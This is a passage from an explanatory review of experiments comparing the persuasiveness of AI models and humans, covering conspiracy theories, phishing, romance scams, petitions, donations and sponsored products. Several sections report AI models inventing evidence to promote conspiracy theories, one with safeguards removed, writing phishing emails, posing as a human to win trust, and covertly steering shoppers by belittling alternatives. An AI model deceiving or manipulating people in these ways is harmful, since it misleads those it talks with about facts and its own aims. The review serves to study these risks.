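| Change to the AI | Effect on persuasive impact, in points |
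|---|---|
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with basic instructions | +2.3 (1.8 to 2.8) |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) |
| Selecting the most promising of several draft replies, Llama models | +2.3 |
| Selecting the most promising of several draft replies, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Further training on successful conversations, Llama models | +0.3 (not significant) |
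| Information about the participant | +0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) |

The estimate for computing power, a common measure of a model's size, is based on all the models together. Among models that companies had already trained in their own ways, size made no detectable difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which were probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the Levers study would predict from making today's largest models a hundred times bigger. How a company trains a model after the initial stage seems to matter more than the model's size.

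To select replies, the researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's attitude. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 drafts, and the software sent the one predicted to change the person's attitude most. This raised the impact of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The models in the expert study did not use this method, so they may not represent the most persuasive AI that someone could have built at the time.

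Information about the participant made little difference. Depending on the experiment, a model might receive the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, or also details such as their age, education and party. No method of using this information added more than 1 point. The GPT-4 debates left it unclear whether personal information helps, but this much larger study suggests it helps a little.

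The instructions to use facts led the models to make more claims. The newer GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation with these instructions and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more impact. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable variation between conditions, and 75 per cent among models that companies had trained.

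This is better evidence than the comparison between debaters and the AI, because the instructions were assigned at random and the AI replied at its usual speed. But telling the AI to use facts may change the tone of its messages, or how well they answer the participant, as well as the number of facts. The correlation between claims and impact was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one.

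The results from selecting replies also suggest that the number of claims explains only part of the AI's persuasiveness. In the Llama models, selection added 2.3 points of impact but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15 per cent of the gain. The rest must have come from something else, perhaps from choosing better claims.

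When the AI was more persuasive, it was often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings of a sample agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was instructed to use facts and 78 per cent under other instructions. This version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. In the 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

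The false claims may not be what persuaded people. A model that has to produce 25 facts may run out of ones it can state accurately. To test whether false claims increase persuasion, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make information up. Its impact fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. Better evidence is that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive.

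The Levers study predicted that AI could overtake even elite human persuaders, because no human can produce as much information as quickly. The expert study later found that AI had overtaken them.

### Confident wording

Liu and colleagues suggest instead that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive partly because it sounded more certain. In the quiz study, it had a compliance rate of 67.5 per cent, against 59.9 per cent for the paid humans.

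The researchers counted three groups of words in the chats. *Hedges*, such as "maybe" and "probably", express doubt. *Boosters*, such as "very" and "deeply", add emphasis. *Maximizers*, such as "completely" and "totally", express the highest degree. Claude used fewer hedges and boosters than the humans, but more maximizers.

To find out whether this helped, Liu and colleagues used a *mediation analysis*, which splits an effect into two steps. They estimated that Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than the humans did. They also estimated that, among persuaders of the same type, one more maximizer per 100 words went with about 10.4 points more compliance. Multiplying the two estimates links about 1.5 points of Claude's lead to maximizers (0.8 to 2.8).

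The researchers repeated the analysis with five features together: the three groups of words, the total number of words and how positive the language was. Maximizers then accounted for 1.4 points of a 7.9-point lead, or about 18 per cent, and were the only feature with a statistically significant share.

The maximizers themselves seem unlikely to have caused this. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, or 700 in a ten-question quiz, so 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words comes to about one extra word in the whole quiz. More likely, a persuader who writes "completely" also does other things that make people comply. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that maximizers may stand in for features they didn't measure. They planned this analysis after the experiment and didn't randomly assign persuaders to sound confident or cautious.

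The word list is also an odd measure of confidence. It has only eight words and leaves out "definitely", which Liu and colleagues mention as an example of a maximizer and Claude uses repeatedly in the chats they reprint. The list does include "ultimately", which often has nothing to do with certainty.

DeepSeek v3, which Liu and colleagues tested in a follow-up, used maximizers even more often than Claude. Yet it was less persuasive, with a compliance rate of 62.6 per cent against Claude's 67.2 on the kinds of question that appeared in both experiments. The mediation analysis suggests that confident wording may have helped DeepSeek too, but something else about its messages must have cancelled out the benefit.

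The quiz study's results are compatible with the explanation from the expert study. In the analysis with all five features, the number of words accounted for an estimated 4.8 points of Claude's lead, over three times as much as maximizers did. This estimate wasn't statistically significant, but its interval ran from −1.4 to +10.9, so the data can't rule out that length explains all of the lead or none of it. Claude wrote about five times as much as the humans, and with a difference that large, it is very difficult to separate the effect of writing more from the effect of being Claude.

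Persuaders who sound confident also tend to give more information. For one question, both persuaders had to steer someone towards *The Scream* as Edvard Munch's famous painting. The human said he knew Munch well and that Munch had painted it. Claude said it was definitely *The Scream*, described the face and the orange sky, pointed out that the other painting didn't exist and later added a sale price. If Claude's answer was more convincing, the reason could be the word "definitely", the details or both.

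In the expert study, the AI instead used fewer maximizers than the humans. It also used fewer boosters and hedges, and adjusting for all three did not reduce its lead. So even if maximizers helped Claude persuade people in the quiz, they can't explain why the AI beat the debaters.

The difference in task may be the main reason. A quiz question has a right answer, and someone who doesn't know it wants to find out whether their partner does. Sounding sure is useful evidence of that, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people took confident speakers to be more knowledgeable. On a policy question, such as whether Britain should abolish the two-child benefit cap, the persuadee learns little from a stranger's certainty and probably needs reasons.

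The instructions differed too. Liu and colleagues told Claude to write short, casual messages, as if typing in a hurry, and it wrote about 30 words at a time. A message that short has room for one or two facts, so a confident tone could make up much of it. In the expert study, the AI had instructions to persuade with information and had nearly 300 words to do it in. Long passages of evidence may contain fewer words like "absolutely" per 100 words, however confident the writer is.

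The persuaders had also changed. The expert study used newer models from several companies, and DeepSeek's results show that a model's style can vary even when the task stays the same. The study's human persuaders included champion debaters, who may well sound more certain than online workers typing a few words per message.

Claude wrote about five times as many words as the humans in the quiz, and the AI's messages in the expert study were also about five times as long as the debaters'. Limiting the AI to human length eliminated its lead over the debaters. Liu and colleagues didn't count claims or set such a limit for Claude, so nobody knows whether it would still have led in the quiz with one.

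## False claims and deception

An AI that makes 37 claims in one conversation has many chances to say something false, even without instructions to deceive. In the quiz study, persuaders often had such instructions, and Liu and colleagues found that Claude beat the paid humans at deceptive as well as honest persuasion. These are different ways of misleading people, and a persuader can also mislead without making any false claims:

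- *Instructed deception.* The persuader has instructions to make people believe something false. An example is a quiz persuader who has to steer someone towards the wrong answer.
- *Unprompted falsehood.* The persuader has instructions only to persuade, but makes false claims along the way. A model that argues for raising the state pension age might give a wrong figure for life expectancy.
- *Selective truth.* Every claim is true, but the persuader leaves out whatever would weaken the case. The same model could say, correctly, that people live longer than they used to, and not mention that people in poorer areas die years earlier.

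A single conversation can involve more than one of instructed deception, unprompted falsehoods and selective truth, since a persuader told to deceive may use only true facts. Researchers know about instructed deception because they wrote the instructions, but they find unprompted falsehoods only if they check the claims. Selective truth is the hardest to measure, because someone has to judge what the persuader should have added.

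Jones and Bergen don't count a model's accidental false claims as what they call strategic deception. They still count them as deception in a broad sense, partly because it is often hard to tell why a model's output was false, and partly because false information can do harm whatever its cause.

### How accurate the persuaders were in the expert study

Hackenburg and colleagues used software to fact-check every message from the human and AI persuaders. The software identified the checkable claims in each message, then searched the web for evidence on each one.

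Some models were more accurate on average than the human groups and others were far less accurate, so a single figure for "AI" would mean little. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so the effect of AI persuasion on what people know depends on what it replaces. An AI that gets a tenth of its facts wrong could be more accurate than some campaigners and less accurate than others.

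A persuader can also make more false claims than another even when a smaller share of its claims are false. Suppose 10 per cent of the AI's 37 claims are false, compared with 20 per cent of a coached debater's 4.6. The AI is more accurate, but the person talking with it reads 3.7 false claims instead of 0.9.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which fits the results of the Levers study. This suggests that false claims are neither more nor less persuasive than accurate ones. However, the researchers didn't randomly vary the number of false claims, so the models that made more of them may have been persuasive for other reasons.

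Persuadees also had little sense of when they were being misled. The correlation between how much they felt lied to and the share of inaccurate claims was only 0.05, so one accounts for about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in the other. Measurement error probably can't explain a figure this low, although it does make correlations look weaker than they are. If the software's estimate of the inaccurate share correlated at 0.8 with the true share, and people's ratings correlated at 0.7 with what they really felt, the true correlation would be 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.09.

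The automated fact-checking software might miss a vague claim or count one claim as two, and its web search might return a page that is wrong or out of date. The best evidence that such checks are reliable comes from the Levers study, where Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 (interval 0.79 to 0.88) between a similar system's ratings and those of professional fact-checkers. But a correlation shows only that two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If the software had rated every claim 10 points too generously, the correlation would have been the same, but the measured share of inaccurate claims would have been too low.

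Humans may seem more accurate than AI partly because their claims are less specific. Someone typing quickly might say that lots of nurses come from abroad, whereas a model is more likely to give an exact percentage, which is easier to get wrong. The software also judges claims one at a time, so it can't detect a misleading selection of true ones.

### AI arguing for and against conspiracy theories

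Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested AI instructed to deceive people about conspiracy theories, which are usually false. Their four experiments, with 3,996 American adults, can show whether an AI is more persuasive when it argues for what is true, but not whether it deceives people better than humans do, because they had no human persuaders.

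Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Popular topics included the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the Moon landings. Only people with ratings between 25 and 75 continued. The software randomly assigned them to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. They typically sent four or five messages, then rated their confidence in the theory again. An automated check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true, so arguing for the theory nearly always meant arguing for something false.

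The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first two tested the standard model and a version with nearly all of its safeguards removed, and allowed both to invent evidence. In the third, researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when AI argued for the theory | Change in belief when AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
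|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, with instructions to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

When allowed to lie, the AI promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. In the first experiment, the difference was 1.5 points in favour of promoting them, with an interval from −1.0 to +4.0. Very large changes were more common with the debunking AI, though. Of the people who talked with it, 16 per cent moved at least 40 points in its direction, compared with 7 per cent for the promoting AI.

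Costello and colleagues left out a control group because earlier work had found almost no change in belief after a chat about something else. Because people were randomly assigned, the AI must have caused the 25.7-point gap between the two groups in the first experiment, but without a control group we can't be sure how much of the gap came from promoting and how much from debunking. If people's belief would have risen by 2 points anyway, the true effects would be 11.6 points for promoting and 14.1 for debunking. The finding that truth had no average advantage is therefore less certain than the finding that the AI could raise or lower belief.

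The participants' ratings support the expert study's finding that people don't notice false claims. In the first experiment, 26.5 per cent of the promoting AI's claims were false, against 11.8 per cent of the debunking AI's. Yet participants rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger, said it told them more that was new, and found the two about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking with the promoting AI. Costello and colleagues suggest one reason is that everyone had chosen a theory they found partly believable, so the debunking AI had to challenge their judgement while the promoting AI affirmed it.

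### What changed when the AI had to be accurate

Instructing the AI to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a theory by nearly two-thirds, while debunking worked about as well as before. The effect of promotion shrank partly because, in about 15 per cent of conversations, the AI didn't argue for the theory as instructed. It often argued against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. In the other 85 per cent, the AI promoted the theory, but less persuasively.

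Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the AI's failure to follow instructions, but their figures suggest a more even split. If the average effect was 4.55 points and the 14.8 per cent of conversations without a real attempt had an effect of −14.4, the effect in the rest must have been

(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 = 7.8 points

So weaker persuasion accounts for the drop from 11.9 to 7.8, and the AI's failure to promote the theory accounts for the drop from 7.8 to 4.6.

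The researchers recruited a new sample for each experiment instead of randomly assigning people to the two sets of instructions, which weakens the comparison. Participants in the third experiment were 48 years old on average, about 11 years younger than those in the second. But debunking had a similar effect in both groups, so the new participants were probably not just harder to persuade.

This result seems to conflict with the Levers study, where telling a model to make things up made no detectable difference. The subject may explain this, because a persuader can find plenty of true facts on either side of a question like the pension age and doesn't need to invent any. Someone arguing that the Moon landings were fake will run out of true evidence much sooner. Accuracy also changed much more here, by about 17 percentage points compared with 2.5 in the Levers study.

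The result also indicates that AI's persuasiveness depends on the kind of claims it makes as well as their number. Averaged over both directions of argument, the AI made 12.6 specific, checkable claims about the theory per conversation in the second experiment and 12.0 in the third, yet it promoted theories much less effectively in the third.

Even so, the AI could mislead people with mostly true statements. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by 5.1 points when the AI had to be accurate, and by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two experiments where it could lie. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, or using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a persuader could correctly say that the flag seems to wave in footage of the Moon landings without explaining that an astronaut had just moved it, and a fact-checker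 who looked only at that claim would find no error.

### Correcting the false beliefs

After the second rating, everyone who had talked with a promoting AI learned that it might have used false information. They then talked with another AI, which had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below. One participant began with 49 per cent confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The first conversation raised this to 99 per cent, and the correction lowered it to 10 per cent.

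The conditions for correction were very favourable. The correction came straight after the deception, dealt with the exact claims the person had just read, and followed an admission that the AI might have misled them. People misled outside an experiment rarely get any of these. But in the fourth experiment, people who had talked with a debunking AI also had a correcting conversation, and the debunking kept its effect, so participants weren't simply agreeing with whichever AI they had talked with last.

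The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by less than 9 points for each of the three models that usually followed the instruction, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. The posts were hypothetical, so the result concerns intentions.

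### Whether models refuse to deceive

The fourth experiment tested four newer models with their normal safeguards and again allowed them to invent evidence. Its results are some of the most direct evidence from 2026 on whether commercial models will follow instructions to deceive.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it did | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
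| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

Despite its instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6 per cent, so people came away believing the theory less. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, had followed the instructions 97 per cent of the time, the same rate as the version without safeguards. The other three companies' models still usually complied.

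Among those three models, the lower a model's share of false claims, the more persuasive it was. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the results don't support the idea that lying more makes a model more persuasive.

GPT-5.2 does not necessarily refuse all requests to deceive people. A model could refuse to promote a conspiracy theory, which is easy to recognise as harmful, but agree to argue that the wrong painting is by Munch, which is less obviously so. The four companies have since released newer models, which may respond differently.

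### Simulated fraud

Fraud is one of the few areas where researchers have compared AI with people who are skilled at deception. One common form is phishing, in which a message tricks someone into clicking a link or giving away information. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent harmless test emails to 101 volunteers. The volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but didn't know the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked the link.

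In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, an ordinary scam email got 12 per cent of people to click. Emails by human experts and emails by AI each got 54 per cent, and AI emails with some human help got 56 per cent. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the AI performed on par with the experts, but with only about 25 people per group, the interval for the difference between the two extends roughly 28 points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored an email to each person, so the experiment compares two ways of running a campaign more than two writers with the same task.

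AI may have improved quickly at writing phishing emails. In an experiment with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) found that 30 to 44 per cent of people clicked on emails by GPT-4, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules. The two experiments used different emails and participants, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the change.

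The evidence comparing AI with amateurs is even more limited. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) describes a pilot study in which 25 people ranked personalised text messages written by GPT-4 and by students with no experience of writing them. Participants said they would click on 28 per cent of the AI's messages and 21 per cent of the students', a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also couldn't tell which messages came from the AI.

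All of these experiments used single messages, so nobody had to keep up a deception or answer a suspicious question. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to conversation in its study of romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks gaining someone's trust before asking for money. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged friendly text messages with two partners. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners had invented identities and similar instructions for building trust. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to try a harmless app.

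The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human (P = 0.007), and 46 per cent did what the AI asked, compared with 18 per cent for the human. If all 22 received both requests, that is about 10 people against 4. The difference would be statistically significant if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's (P = 0.03), but not if none of them did (P = 0.18). The AI and the human also recommended different apps for different reasons, and one app may have been more appealing.

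The human partners weren't professionals either. They were university staff with six hours of training who took part during their normal working hours, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have far more practice and pressure to succeed. The volunteers also sent the AI between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages. It may have held their interest better, but the staff may also have had less time to chat.

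### Tested and untested combinations

Sorting the experiments by who the humans were, and by whether they had to deceive anyone, shows where the evidence is missing. (Costello and colleagues' experiments aren't included, since they had no human persuaders.)

| Human persuaders | No instruction to deceive | Deception part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Expert study (random and selected laypeople); GPT-4 debates | Conversation: quiz study; Gressel and colleagues. Single messages: *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* |
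| Experts or professionals | Expert study (debaters and canvassers) | Conversation: none found. Single messages: Heiding and colleagues; *Devising and Detecting Phishing* |

No published experiment appears to have had both professionals and an AI try to deceive people in conversation, and the results from other combinations don't settle how they would compare. Deceiving someone may depend more on noticing and responding to doubt, which experienced professionals might do well. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of romance scams, who said that criminal groups still leave the decisive last stage to their most skilled humans. This shows that the groups trust those people more than AI at that stage, though they may never have tested an AI in that role.

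On the other hand, as Jones and Bergen point out, a model doesn't face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that discourage people from lying. An honest fundraiser told to deceive might do it reluctantly and badly, even for a bonus. An AI can also invent facts as fast as it can state real ones, while a human has to think them up and keep them consistent. Researchers could test this fairly safely by giving champion debaters the quiz study's task, with harmless questions, a bonus for each wrong answer they talk someone into, and a correction at the end.

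## Testing real actions and lasting effects

Costello and colleagues' AI raised people's belief in conspiracy theories, but didn't detectably raise the share who would post in support of them. Most results in the expert study are also changes in belief or attitude, measured minutes after a conversation. People can change a rating without giving anything up, but acting may take money or time, or cause embarrassment. Someone can become convinced that a charity does good work and still not donate to it. A conversation can also lead someone to act on a cause they already agreed with.

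### Getting people to sign petitions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both attitudes and actions after the same conversations to find out whether the two change together. Their two experiments ("the petition study" below) collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. The software randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. An AI then tried to get them to sign it in a conversation that averaged about seven minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

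People who said they were willing to sign had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click to sign. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

| Action | First experiment (8,000 people) | Second experiment (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
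| Sent charity money to the petition's organisation, not elsewhere | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated to the organisation | +4.9 percentage points | Not measured |
| Clicks to earn money for the organisation (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant without one petition, about child poverty. The effects on signing were much more consistent. They were similar to or larger than those in many earlier experiments with other methods, including face-to-face canvassing, but the petition study itself had no human persuaders.

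The AI therefore changed what people did as well as what they thought. But the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. In the first experiment, which had 15 conditions (five models, each with three kinds of instructions), the correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was only 0.05. In the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18.

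These correlations compare conditions, so they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were more likely to sign. They are also very imprecise. By the standard formula, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.47 to +0.55 for the first correlation and from −0.60 to +0.79 for the second. The petition study could have missed a fairly strong relationship, especially as the eight strategies differed little in how many people they got to sign.

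The results for individual strategies are better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, instructions to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other instructions, but the two raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, giving facts was again among the most effective ways to change attitudes but the least effective at getting people to sign, adding 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments added 20.6. Letting the AI choose from all the strategies added the most, 23.7 points.

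Facts still had a large effect, 16.2 points, but they had no special advantage. In the expert study, the AI's lead in changing attitudes seems to depend largely on how much information it can provide. If information matters less for actions, that lead might not carry over to them.

In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on attitudes came mainly from people who didn't already support the petition, while the effects on actions came mainly from people who did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. A supporter of voting reform needs no convincing but may never have come across a petition to sign. In the expert study, the AI's lead in changing attitudes was largest among people who started out less favourable, who may be the least likely to act.

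### Raising money for Save the Children

The expert study's last experiment tested the AI's lead with real money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 each. Unlike in the experiment on attitudes, the canvassers were raising money, and for a charity their firm knew well.

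The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. It was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had worked in the petition study. The persuadees chatted by text with the AI or a canvasser, typically for ten minutes, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. A control group talked with an AI about something unrelated and got the same choice.

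Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p, a difference of 14.7p.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, because 21.3 / 6.6 is about 3.2. In the first version of their paper, they estimated 17.2p for the AI and 6.4p for the canvassers, a gap of 10.8p (interval 6.4 to 15.1), and wrote "nearly 3x" (17.2 / 6.4 is about 2.7). The estimate for the canvassers hardly changed between versions, so the higher ratio comes from the higher estimate for the AI.

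The ratio is easy to misread because it compares how much each persuader added to the average donation, not the total raised. If the control group gave 44p on average, the canvassers' group would have given about 51p and the AI's group about 65p, so the AI would have raised only 1.3 times as much in total as the canvassers.

The ratio is also unstable because the canvassers' effect was small and uncertain, so the difference in pence is a better summary. In the first version, the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0p to 12.8p. With an AI effect of 17.2p, the AI would be nearly nine times as effective as the canvassers if their true effect was 2p, but only 1.4 times as effective if it was 12p.

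The AI raised more money than the canvassers because more people gave and those who gave donated more on average. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI (interval 2.6 to 9.5), and the average donation among those who gave was 12.9p higher (10.0 to 15.8).

If 78 per cent of the people the canvassers tried to persuade donated, and these donors gave 65p on average, that comes to 51p per person approached. With the AI, 84 per cent would donate, giving 78p on average, or about 65p per person approached. Raising only the share who donated would have added about 4p, and raising only the average donation would have added about 10p. The starting figures are invented, but larger donations would also account for most of the difference with any others that fit the published gaps.

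The comparison of donation sizes among donors has a weakness, because the people who gave when asked by the AI were not quite the same kind of people as those who gave when asked by the canvassers. If the AI won over some reluctant donors who gave only 10p, they would lower its average per donor even though they raised its total. Comparing average donations across everyone, including those who gave nothing, avoids this problem.

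Persuadees also rated their partner on seven methods that might lead people to donate, such as stirring their emotions or making them imagine regretting giving nothing. The AI scored higher than human persuaders on all seven, although its instructions mentioned only one. Its largest lead, 15 points, was on helping people plan how they would act. The AI may have used all seven methods, or people may have rated it higher on everything because they liked it more. It also scored higher on empathy and on how enjoyable the conversation was.

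This is the best evidence so far that AI can outperform professionals at getting people to act, but it comes from one model, one charity and 18 people from one firm. The stakes were also very low, since the persuadees were deciding what to do with £1 they had just received. A person who gives away most of a small windfall might still refuse to set up a monthly payment. The situation also seems to matter a lot. In the petition study's first experiment, where the AI was mainly trying to get a signature, it raised donations by only 4.9 per cent of the bonus.

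The canvassers again had to type, and the AI again had instructions based on earlier research into what works. But it wasn't given the best available strategy, which combined several methods and had got more people to sign petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't test an AI limited to human speed and message length in this experiment, so it can't show whether writing more helped the AI raise more money.

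### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone the persuaders had talked with to a follow-up survey. The median delay was ten months for people from the first two studies, five months for the attitude study with canvassers, and four and a half months for the donation experiment. People from the attitude studies rated the same policies again, while those from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus and decided again how much to give.

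| Effect on attitudes, in points | Straight after the conversation | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 5.6 | 1.5 |

About 15 per cent of the AI's original effect remained, and about 5 per cent of the humans'. With so little left of either, this isn't good evidence that AI persuasion lasts longer. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points, about a quarter of its original size.

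A single follow-up also can't show how quickly the effects faded. If the AI's effect had shrunk at a steady rate over ten months, it would have halved roughly every three and a half months. But most of it might have disappeared in the first week. The difference matters to a political campaign because an effect that lasts three months could decide an election, while one that lasts three days usually couldn't.

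Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't preregistered the follow-up, meaning they hadn't published their plan for it in advance. But they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original studies, which left them less freedom to pick an analysis that gave a striking result. If people who remembered a conversation well were more likely to answer the follow-up survey, the true effects may have faded even more than these figures suggest.

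In the donation experiment, talking with the AI led people to give more on the day, but there was no detectable difference in new donations afterwards. The conversation apparently didn't make them more generous supporters of the charity.

Fading matters less for one-time actions than for repeated ones. Save the Children keeps the money from the first donation whatever the donor thinks five months later, and a signature stays on a petition. The organisation behind the petition also gets an email address, so it can ask for something else before the effect wears off. The effect would need to last for someone who has to keep acting on a new belief, such as by taking a medicine every day.

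### An AI as shop assistant

In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular ebook readers chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in five ways. Four of these were chats, which used five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

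| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

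(The detection score is the share of books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.)

If people had picked books at random, about 20 per cent would have chosen a sponsored one. Chatting with an AI made little difference unless the AI had instructions to promote particular books. Those instructions nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books compared with search. The warning and labels didn't reduce that rate by a statistically significant amount.

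The models steered people toward sponsored books partly by making the other books look worse. They often added caveats to the other books' descriptions, or kept those descriptions short and flat. These two practices were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book, although the researchers didn't vary them at random. The models rarely made things up, and persuaded people mostly through what they emphasized or left out.

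Choosing a book cost the participants nothing, so the researchers tested how much they wanted it by offering them $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the five groups. Salvi and colleagues argue that the AI must have created genuine conviction, because otherwise the people it had persuaded would have given up their books more readily.

That reading is reasonable, but the AI changed which book people chose without detectably changing whether they preferred a book to a dollar. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the chat versions would make people want their books enough to keep more of them. They found no evidence of this, though with about 400 people per group, the experiment could have missed a difference of around six percentage points. When people then learned which books were sponsored and could decide again, the share who kept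 theirs fell by about 5 points in the three groups with a persuasive AI, compared with 1.2 points in the search group.

The experiment had no human seller, so it can't show whether AI sells better than people do. A good bookseller told to promote certain titles might also have got 61 per cent of customers to choose them.

### AI against sales staff

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compares AI with human sellers on real websites. Tannenbaum's company makes Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. From May to September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned their visitors to Javo, to an agent based on a leading general-purpose model, or to no agent. On the 20 sites that had their own live-chat staff, some visitors got a human instead.

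On those 20 sites, 11.26 per cent of visitors who chatted with Javo made a purchase or took an equivalent step, such as a booking, compared with 11.20 per cent of those who chatted with a human. A conversation with Javo cost only 1.8 per cent as much as one with a human, so a company might prefer the AI even if it was no more persuasive than its staff.

The general-purpose model may have done worse than the staff. Across all 100 sites, Javo's success rate was 21.6 per cent higher than that model's (interval 16.9 to 26.3). If the same was true on the 20 sites with staff, the general-purpose model's rate would have been about 9.3 per cent, nearly 2 points below the humans'. In the expert study, by contrast, general-purpose models beat champion debaters.

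These figures need independent confirmation, because Tannenbaum was testing his own company's product. The comparison with staff also has a statistical problem, because it covers only visitors who chose to chat, and different kinds of visitors may have done so in each group. Javo greeted visitors on product pages after 25 seconds, while the human group saw the site's usual chat button. If the greeting drew in people who were only browsing, Javo's audience was harder to persuade than the staff's. The paper appeared before its own 30-day window for refunds and cancellations had closed, so its revenue figures can't have been final.

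### Where the humans won

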